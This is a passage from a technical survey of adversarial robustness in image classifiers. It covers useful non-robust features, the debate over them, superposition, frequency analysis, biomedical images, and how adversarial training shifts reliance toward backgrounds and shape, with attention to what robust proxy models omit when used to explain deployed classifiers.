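Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known account of the missing cues. They consider a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, whether or not a neuron computes it. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call it *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if

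$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,$$

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma>0$, if this remains true when an adversary picks the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$.

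The simplest features are weighted sums of pixel values, $f(x)=a^{\top}x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^{\top}x$. For these, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

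Here $\|a\|_*$ is the largest change in $a^{\top}x$ that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. A feature that sums many pixels is easy to attack, because the adversary can push each pixel slightly in the wrong direction.

Suppose one hospital treats only sick patients and another treats only healthy ones, and both supply small scans of 3,072 values each. The first hospital's scanner adds 0.01 to some values and subtracts 0.01 from the others in a fixed pattern, and the second hospital's scanner does the reverse. The values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so nobody could see the pattern. But if we add the values that the first scanner raises and subtract the ones it lowers, the sign of the total gives the right label 99.7% of the time. The usefulness of this total is 0.94, and an adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 can reduce it by 1.48, to about −0.5.

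Suppose the scans also contain a visible sign of disease, a patch whose brightness averages 0.3 above or below the overall mean depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each label. The patch gives the right label only 84% of the time and has a usefulness of 0.71, but the same perturbation budget reduces that usefulness by only 0.04. A model trained in the ordinary way would rely mostly on the scanner pattern, while an adversarially trained model would have to stop using that pattern and use the patch. An explanation of the robust model would then correctly show the patch, but it would miss most of what determines the standard model's predictions.

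### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether real photographs contain such features. In the first, they replaced each CIFAR-10 training picture with another chosen at random, which they altered using Engstrom and colleagues' inversion method to match the original's representation in a robust network. Each replacement kept the original's label. This "robustified" dataset should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. As a control, they made a second dataset in the same way using a standard network. They then trained new networks on each dataset with standard training and tested them on the unmodified test photographs.

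| Training data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Matched to the robust network | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Matched to the standard network | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

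A network trained on the robustified pictures was fairly robust without adversarial training, so the vulnerability of standard networks comes at least partly from their training data. The control pictures matter more for proxies. They mostly still look like the random pictures they started from, whose content is unrelated to the label, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of real photographs correctly.

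The second experiment controls the invisible part more tightly. Ilyas and colleagues chose a different class as the target for each training picture, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict the target, and gave the picture the target's label. They chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, where every dog, for example, was labeled "frog". To a person, every label in the fixed-rule dataset looks wrong.

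| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These are accuracies on ordinary test photographs with the correct labels. The fixed-rule result is the stronger evidence, because a network that had learned the visible content of its training pictures would call every test dog a frog and score close to zero. The actual network could reach 43.7% only if the perturbation that turns a dog into a "frog" has something in common with real photographs of frogs.

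So a standard network can get real accuracy from patterns that adversarial training teaches the proxy to ignore. Neither the experiment nor the accuracy gap between standard and robust networks shows how much it gets from them when the visible content is informative too. On CIFAR-10 the gap is only 4.4 points, but the standard network may also be using non-robust features on the many photographs that both networks classify correctly.

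Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures, which were made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Standard networks therefore seem to share many of their non-robust features. Robust proxies lack these features, so examining several proxies instead of one would not fill the gap.

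Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves" as long as models rely on such features. This seems right for pictures but too strong for explanations in general. Nobody would recognise the scanner pattern in a heatmap, but any doctor would understand the sentence "the classifier tells the two hospitals' scanners apart", which would also be faithful to the model. However, the engineer couldn't arrive at that sentence from pictures produced by a proxy that ignores the pattern.

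### Features and bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) questioned the version of the experiment with random targets. A perturbation towards "frog" might make a picture slightly greener, and a network could then learn the colour, an ordinary robust cue. Goh trained a linear classifier on the CIFAR-10 pictures using only ten provably robust features. With random targets it reached 23.5% on the test photographs, where guessing gives 10%, and Goh calls this a weak lower bound on the leakage. With the fixed rule it scored 6.81%, below chance. Some of the 63.3% from random targets therefore comes from cues that a robust proxy could share, so the fixed rule's 43.7% is the safer figure for what the invisible patterns can do alone.

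Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a different kind of adversarial example by searching for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points, still give the right answer. In the $\ell_2$ norm, these examples fooled their target 99.3% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary adversarial examples. A new network trained on them also learned nothing about the invisible patterns. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment, training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 33.2% accuracy on the correct labels, while training on the new ones gave 2.8%.

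A bug in this sense is a sensitivity that adds nothing to accuracy. Nakkiran also produced one in a task with no fragile cues, which was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones when a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, but a ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01. If a proxy lacks a bug like this, its explanation of ordinary photographs loses little. The engineer therefore can't use how easily an adversary fools her classifier to judge how much her proxy omits.

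In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. This narrower claim is enough for the case against the engineer's premise.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is a weaker point. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition, such as a feeder detector with meaningless noise added. A proxy that showed the feeder but not the noise would omit nothing of interest. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has such features. But the fixed-rule experiment doesn't depend on the definition. If the perturbations had changed only the noise, the new network would have learned to connect the visible content with the wrong labels and would have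 failed on the test photographs.

### What the missing patterns might be

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept these results but disagree about what the networks learned. They tested whether the patterns are useful for anything besides learning from labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the inversion procedure and trained networks on them without labels, on tasks such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on ordinary photographs. Across training methods, the lowest ratio was 0.791 on the robust version and 0.307 on the non-robust one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one method of training, rather than real features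 of the objects.

This is a reasonable objection to the word "feature", but it does little to support the engineer's premise. If her classifier learned from labels, it could have picked up a shortcut that works only for learning from labels. The finding matters more if her classifier is built on a network trained without labels, since that network may have missed these shortcuts. It probably has others, because Li and colleagues found that the non-robust features of such networks didn't carry over to other training methods either.

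They also found that networks trained on the robustified pictures are less robust than the original tests suggested. Under a stronger $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 4/255, these networks were only about 12% accurate. The separation of photographs into robust and non-robust parts is therefore approximate.

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause inside the network. A layer with a few hundred dimensions can represent thousands of features if it gives them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called *superposition*. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature $j$ from the layer's activations $h$ as

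$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary photographs because few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many features slightly. If 500 features each overlap with $j$ by 0.05 and the adversary raises each by 0.04, the reading of $j$ rises by 1, although nothing in the picture resembles $j$.

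In small artificial networks with known features, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks pointed in almost exactly the direction this formula predicts. As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on another network rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

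Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks. For ImageNet models, they had to measure superposition indirectly, using *sparse autoencoders*, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long learned list of features. Reconstructions were more accurate for more robust ResNet-18s, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is suggestive, but a robust network's activations might also be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer ways. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't manipulate superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes.

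On Gorton and Lewis's account, the new networks learned something from the mislabelled pictures because the perturbations activate combinations of ordinary, useful features through interference. If so, a standard network might classify unaltered photographs mainly with features that a person could recognise, packed too tightly to read off single neurons. The proxy would still have to drop some of these features, perhaps including the shape of a bill or the markings on a throat, because, as Gorton and Lewis point out, a network with less superposition has less capacity. But an engineer could hope to find the missing features in the deployed model and understand them, which she couldn't do with an invisible pattern. Neither paper identifies the features that standard networks use on ordinary photographs, so we don't know which kind of omission is more common.

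### Fine detail and far-off images

One rough way to find out how much a deployed model uses fragile cues is to measure the level of detail it draws on. A picture is a sum of low frequencies, which make up its broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies, which make up fine texture and sharp edges. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, divide the frequencies into bands and calculate how much each band contributes to a model's predictions. For band $i$ and a model $f$, the contribution is

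$$\varphi_f(i)=\mathbb{E}_S\Big[I\big(f(X_{S\cup\{i\}});Y\big)-I\big(f(X_S);Y\big)\Big],$$

where $X_S$ is the picture with only the bands in $S$, and $I$ is the mutual information between the model's output and the label $Y$. The formula averages the information that band $i$ adds to different combinations $S$ of the other bands.

In the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, Luo and colleagues equate robust features with low frequencies and non-robust features with high frequencies. Natural photographs contain little signal at high frequencies, so a small perturbation overwhelms the signal there first. The models that relied more on low frequencies also tended to make smaller errors under attack.

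Frequency is only an approximate guide to robustness. The outline of a feeder contains high frequencies and is perfectly visible, while a very faint tint over the whole picture is a low-frequency cue that an adversary can easily reverse. If the high bands contribute a lot, the engineer therefore knows that a robust proxy may omit a lot, but not what it omits. She also can't dismiss fine patterns just because each one looks useless by itself. When Goh compared linear features for telling trucks from frogs, the high-frequency ones were both less useful and less robust than the others. Goh found a useful non-robust feature only after pooling many weak ones, as in the scanner example.

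A more sweeping claim about what separates standard networks from people comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class with a confidence above 90%, and estimate how many dimensions this set has. From the variances $\lambda_j$ of a sample of such images along its principal directions, they calculate

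$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

which is 1 if the images vary in a single direction and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all directions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per picture, a standard network's set had about 3,060 dimensions and the most robust networks' sets about 250. Real photographs of one class had about 10. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 came to more than 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for the photographs.

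Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't be the full explanation, because robust networks shrink the entire set rather than ignoring particular features. The sampling method weakens that argument, because each sample starts as random noise and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If a standard network needs only a tiny change to become confident, its samples will be almost as varied as the noise. The figure of 3,060 may therefore mostly reflect how easy standard networks are to fool.

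The result still exposes a large omission. A proxy's picture of a hummingbird does not show the countless noise images that the engineer's classifier would also confidently label as hummingbirds. This usually matters little to her, because customers do not photograph random noise. But someone defending the classifier against deliberate attack would need to know about these images. The picture would mislead them even about the proxy, because the set of images that the proxy labels as hummingbirds is also far larger than the set of real hummingbird photographs.

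### Medical images

Photographs of animals are an easy test because the animal is usually large and visible, but in medical images the diagnosis may depend on fine texture. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the mislabelling experiment on five collections, including microscope images of tissue, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They used random targets, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

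On the tissue images, a network trained only on the invisible patterns reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the kind of leakage Goh found with random targets, but the scores are well above chance in all five collections.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on all five collections, by about 2 to 12 points. Accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue images and from 82.90% to 72.60% on the retinal scans. But when Mouton and colleagues altered the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the robust network did better than the standard one in four of the five collections. On the altered tissue images, the robust network averaged 45.78% and the standard network 24.89%. On the altered retinal scans, the robust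 network averaged 60.90% and the standard network 27.72%.

An engineer who used such a robust network as a proxy would therefore miss patterns that contribute to her classifier's accuracy on familiar images, and she would underestimate how badly it fails when the images change. Mouton and colleagues plausibly attribute the failures to the non-robust features, though they compared whole networks and didn't remove particular patterns from a trained one.

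The X-ray results show that accuracy reveals little about what a proxy leaves out. The adversarially trained network scored 83.68%, only about two points more than the network that had learned from invisible patterns. Two classifiers can detect pneumonia almost equally well while using largely different evidence. If the adversarially trained network served as a proxy for the other, its explanation could clearly show an inflamed lung alongside a correct diagnosis, yet have little to do with how the deployed model reached that diagnosis.

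### When an omission matters

In the bird feeder example, the omission is mostly harmless. Suppose the engineer's classifier also recognises hummingbirds by an invisible pattern in their feathers. The proxy won't reveal this, but she can still test her classifier on photographs of empty feeders. If it labels them as hummingbirds, the fault is real whatever else the classifier uses, and adding labelled pictures of empty feeders to the training data is still a sensible remedy. The feather pattern may make the fault milder than it is in the proxy, and so less urgent to fix.

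Omitting the scanner pattern hides a serious fault in the classifier. The proxy's explanation shows the visible patch, a doctor confirms that this is the right place to look, and the hospital approves the classifier. A third hospital then starts using it with a scanner that leaves no pattern. The classifier loses the cue behind most of its 99.7% accuracy, while the proxy still scores 84%. More test scans from the first two hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because they all contain the pattern. This case is hypothetical, and Mouton and colleagues did not test for scanner signatures, but their results make it plausible.

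The budget determines whether the proxy can learn such a cue, and it also affects how much robust and standard models overlap internally. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.005 instead of 4/255, the scanner pattern would keep a robust usefulness of 0.47, and the proxy could rely on it. But a visualization of the pattern would be a faint speckle that most people would take for noise, so lowering the budget makes the proxy more complete without necessarily making the cue easier to recognise.

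The norm used in adversarial training also matters, because a proxy may ignore cues that people can see. Suppose one hospital stamps a 5-by-5-pixel mark in the corner of its colour images, and the mark differs from the background by 0.3 in every value. Anyone who looked at the corner would see it. Yet erasing it changes the image by only 2.6 in the $\ell_2$ norm, within the usual budget of 3. An adversary could therefore add or remove the mark, so adversarial training would discourage the proxy from using it. An adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 could barely alter the mark. An engineer who suspects small stamps or labels should therefore prefer a proxy trained in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and look at the corners of her training images herself.

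## How adversarial training changes what a model relies on

Suppose the engineer's classifier and her proxy both respond to bird feeders. She can still misjudge how severe the fault is, because the proxy is a guide to severity only if both networks rely on feeders about equally. They may not, partly because a network without fine cues has to rely on the cues that remain. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found another reason, which applies even when no cue is more fragile than the rest. An adversary with a fixed budget does less damage to a model that spreads its weight over many features than to one that puts it all on a few. Adversarial training therefore favours using any feature that correlates with the label, including spurious ones.

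### The cost of relying on few features

The theory covers linear regression, where a model predicts a number $Y$ as a weighted sum $\theta^\top X$ of features $X$. The features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the true relation is $Y=\theta_{\text{opt}}^\top X+W$, where $W$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Only core features have a nonzero weight in $\theta_{\text{opt}}$. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information about $Y$ once the core ones are known. With enough data, standard training finds $\theta_{\text{opt}}$ and so gives the spurious features zero weight.

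Adversarial training minimises a different loss:

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\theta^\top(X+\delta)\big)^2\Big].$$

Let $r=Y-\theta^\top X$ be the error before the attack. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the prediction by $\theta^\top\delta$, which is at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, where $\|\theta\|_*$ is again the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. The adversary can always choose the direction that makes the error worse, so the worst squared error is exactly $(|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$. Expanding the square and averaging gives

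$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r^2]+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,\mathbb{E}|r|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

The error $r$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta_{\text{opt}})^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta_{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$. Its mean absolute value is therefore $c_1\sigma_\theta$, with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Collecting the terms gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

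$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2,\qquad c_2=1-c_1^2.$$

The theorem adds that this loss is convex, so any point where its gradient vanishes is a minimum.

The formula shows that adversarial training trades accuracy, measured by $\sigma_\theta$, against the size of the weights, but it has no explicit term for spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi minimised it numerically for a model with two core and three spurious features. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, larger budgets moved more of the weight onto the spurious features.

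### Two correlated features

With two features, the calculation fits on paper. Let feature 1 be core and feature 2 spurious, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The true weights are $(1,0)$ and the noise $\sigma_w$ is 0.1. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, $\|\theta\|_*$ is the ordinary length of the weight vector, and setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\Sigma(\theta_{\text{opt}}-\theta)=\lambda\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta_{\text{opt}}=\frac{(0.36+\lambda,\;0.8\lambda)}{0.36+2\lambda+\lambda^2}.$$

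Here $\lambda$ is a positive number that depends on the budget. *Ridge regression*, which adds $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights to the ordinary squared error, would find these same weights. The second weight is positive for every positive $\lambda$, so any $\ell_2$ budget makes the model use the spurious feature, unless the budget is large enough to reduce both weights to zero.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Weights | Share of squared weight on the spurious feature |
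|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0% |
| 0.48 | 0.1 | (0.81, 0.14) | 3% |
| 0.87 | 0.5 | (0.53, 0.25) | 18% |
| 1.21 | 2 | (0.28, 0.19) | 31% |

At a budget of 0.87, the new weights have an average squared error of 0.63 under attack, compared with 0.90 for the true weights. But if the features stop being correlated, the robust model's squared error on unperturbed data rises from 0.10 to 0.29, while the standard model's stays at 0.01. An engineer who used the robust model as a proxy here would correctly find that it relies on feature 2, but would be wrong to conclude that the standard model does too.

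*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) derives the same kind of penalty for finite datasets, and likewise finds that $\ell_2$ adversarial training closely resembles ridge regression. It also shows that a large enough budget sets all the weights to zero, which happens here at a budget of about 1.6.

The example needs a powerful adversary, though, with a budget of 0.87, almost one standard deviation of each feature. In a photograph, the usual training budget is only about a twelfth of the change needed to paint out a feeder. If the example's budget were proportionally as small, at about 0.08, the spurious feature would receive less than 0.1% of the squared weight. In photographs, it may matter more that the budget is large compared with small core details, such as throat markings, and small compared with the scenery. The linear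 theory can't be used to determine how large the combined effect is in a deep network.

### Why the $\ell_\infty$ norm differs

Suppose the two features were exact copies. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ would then make identical predictions. An $\ell_2$ adversary could shift the first model's prediction by $\varepsilon$ but the second's by only $0.71\varepsilon$, because it would have to split its budget between the features. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary could move both features by $\varepsilon$ at once, so it would shift both models' predictions by $\varepsilon$. Spreading the weight therefore doesn't reduce the shift an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can cause, and when the correlation is only 0.8, it also lowers accuracy.

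In the two-feature case, $\ell_\infty$ training therefore leaves the spurious weight at exactly zero and only shrinks the core weight. Ribeiro and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training behaves almost like the *lasso*, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports the same sparsity.

The exception is a spurious feature that varies on a larger scale than the core ones, because the same perturbation disturbs it less. If feature 2 in the example is multiplied by $s$, its weight becomes positive once $s$ exceeds $1/0.8=1.25$. An $\ell_\infty$ proxy may therefore still exaggerate the importance of a bold background behind a faint object, though there is no agreed way to measure the scale of a feature in a photograph.

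### Backgrounds in robust ImageNet networks

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested these predictions on 20 adversarially trained networks. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with five $\ell_2$ budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared these networks with standard versions of both architectures.

The clearest test uses ImageNet-9, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. One version takes the new background from another picture of the same class, and the other takes it from a picture chosen at random. The *background gap* is the accuracy a network loses between the first version and the second, where the background no longer indicates the class. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the unnatural edges should affect both about equally.

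Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks had a larger background gap than the standard ones, as did five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the $\ell_2$ ResNet-50 with a budget of 5, the gap was 18.9% of its accuracy on same-class backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. Dividing by accuracy makes the gap look smaller for the more accurate network, so these relative figures somewhat overstate the difference. But in a wider version of the ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ training with a budget of 5 also made the absolute gap 50% larger.

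The second test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of the training pictures show the bird on its matching background. The researchers retrained only the final layer of each network on this task, then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks than in the standard network.

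Waterbirds is weaker evidence about the original ImageNet classifiers because the final layer is new. A robust network might have ignored water when labelling ducks on ImageNet, but water could still be easier for the new layer to extract from the network's features than the shape of a bill. The result mainly shows which information is easy to use from those features. For the $\ell_\infty$ networks, five out of ten and six out of ten are about what one would expect if the training had no effect on average. However, the gaps tend to grow with the budget, so there may be an effect at the larger $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

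A third comparison uses ordinary photographs from ObjectNet, which people took of household objects in their homes, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. It also uses ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage to both object and background. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of accuracy on ImageNet across all the networks, but the fraction for ObjectNet was smaller in the robust networks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi attribute the difference to ObjectNet showing objects without their usual backgrounds.

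But ObjectNet also changes the rotation and viewpoint of the objects, and robust networks handle rotation worse than standard ones. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) reports accuracy on rotated pictures of 73.91% for a standard ResNet-50 and 63.75% for an $\ell_2$-robust one. The two networks were closer on colour and greyscale pictures from the same test suite, at 97.19% and 92.81%. Part of the ObjectNet result may therefore be due to rotation rather than backgrounds, so ImageNet-9 is better evidence about backgrounds.

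### Noise on the object and noise around it

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had noticed the effect before there was a theory for it. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with outlines of the objects drawn by hand. They added noise either to the object or to everything around it, and recorded the accuracies $a_{\text{fg}}$ (noise on the object) and $a_{\text{bg}}$ (noise on the background). Their measure, *relative foreground sensitivity*, is

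$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_{\text{fg}}+a_{\text{bg}}}{2}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible difference for a network with average accuracy $\bar a$. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the difference is 20 points out of a possible 60, so its RFS is 0.33. A negative score means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

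Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of all the groups tested, far below that of standard ResNets. The result held when the researchers added noise of equal $\ell_2$ norm to the object and the background, so it does not come from backgrounds being larger than objects.

Noise is still an imperfect test of reliance. A standard network that recognises a bird by the fine texture of its feathers will lose much of its accuracy when noise covers the bird. A robust network that uses the outline may lose less, which would lower its RFS even if it used the background no more than the standard network did. A second experiment partly answers this objection because it left the object and its texture intact. When the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, robust ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy, although grey backgrounds are unnatural.

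Moayeri, Pope and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that contribute to a prediction, and measured how well the highlighted region overlapped the object. The average overlap was similar across models, despite their large differences in RFS. An engineer who compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from her classifier and her proxy could therefore conclude that both rely on the bird, and miss that one depends much more on the background.

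The background noise test gave a different result on Salient ImageNet-1M. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi introduced this dataset in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), extending Singla and Feizi's masks to over a million images. They compared 42 models and found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious regions. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi examined the two norms separately. On Salient ImageNet-1M, sensitivity to core regions relative to spurious ones fell as the $\ell_2$ budget rose, but $\ell_\infty$ training had no such effect. On RIVAL10, this relative sensitivity fell for both norms.

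Their proposed explanation is the scale of the features. RIVAL10 has ten classes, such as ships and frogs, with very different surroundings. In ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a small change can be enough to turn the usual background of one class into that of another, so an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can easily disrupt the cue. This fits the theory but is a conjecture, since nobody measured the scales. The two tests also differ in their masks, and only the RIVAL10 test required retraining the final layer.

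### Whether low accuracy explains it

Robust networks are less accurate, and a less accurate network may rely more on the background because it is worse at recognising the object. *Corner Cases* cites the ImageNet-9 paper's finding that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Some of the increase in the background gap could therefore come from low accuracy, whatever its cause.

The difference between the norms suggests that accuracy is not the whole explanation. Each $\ell_2$ network in the tests has an $\ell_\infty$ counterpart with similar ImageNet accuracy, and the $\ell_\infty$ network is less accurate in nine of the ten pairs. If low accuracy were responsible, the $\ell_\infty$ networks should have shown the stronger effect, but the $\ell_2$ networks did, as the theory predicts.

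RIVAL10 supports the same conclusion. After the researchers retrained the final layer for the ten classes, the standard ResNet-50 reached 99.10% accuracy, a robust one with a budget of 1 reached 97.29%, and one with a budget of 3 reached 93.82%. The first robust network is much closer to the standard one in accuracy, but both robust networks had similarly low RFS. The later study, however, tested a wider range of budgets and found that RFS falls as the $\ell_2$ budget rises.

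Wang, Moayeri and colleagues found that robust models do worse than expected when the spurious cue is scarce, which suggests the same thing. None of these results cleanly estimates how much of the reliance comes from adversarial training itself. That would require comparing robust models with standard networks made equally inaccurate in some other way, such as by training them on fewer images.

### Cases where robust training reduces the reliance

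Some robust versions of the wider ResNet-50s were counterexamples, with smaller background gaps than the standard network. $\ell_\infty$ training in particular sometimes seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that the gaps are smaller because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. They also acknowledge that their theory does not cover these cases. It explains how $\ell_\infty$ training could leave a spurious feature unused, but not how it could reduce reliance on one, because standard training in their linear model does not use that feature either.

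In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a linear classifier that distinguishes two classes using a core feature and a spurious one, both noisy. Under standard training, the classifier relies on both features. They trained a second classifier on adversarially perturbed data and tested both classifiers on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the class. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the second classifier was more accurate than the first when the spurious correlation in the training data was moderate. It was also more accurate when the correlation was very strong, if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the spurious one did. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, they found no consistent improvement.

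This makes the $\ell_\infty$ counterexamples less puzzling. But the experiments used synthetic data with two features, and Wang, Pan and Wang say that the separability of real image features is hard to measure. An engineer therefore can't use their conditions to predict whether an $\ell_\infty$ proxy will overstate or understate her classifier's reliance on feeders.

Spurious cues can also make a network robust without adversarial training. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi trained standard ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 pictures with a colour tint that usually matched the label. When the test pictures kept the tint, a stronger link between tint and label raised accuracy on unperturbed pictures, and raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. The tint added 0.25 to every pixel in one colour channel, a change of 8 in the $\ell_2$ norm, which is too large for a small perturbation to undo.

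*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found that, of four ImageNet models, the one that relied most on simple frequency patterns was also the most robust to attack. With only four models, this could be a coincidence, but both this and the earlier result fit the idea that adversarial training favours large, simple cues whether or not they belong to the object.

### From texture to shape

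Adversarial training also changes which features of the object itself a network uses. A standard test uses pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) gave 1,200 such pictures to standard and robust networks and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. A standard ResNet-50 chose the shape in 22.20% of these answers, and a robust one with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 chose it in 70.36%. Gavrikov and colleagues found the same shift for both norms, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

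Chen and colleagues then altered ImageNet photographs that both ResNet-50s had classified correctly, which removes the most obvious effect of the difference in accuracy.

| Alteration | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
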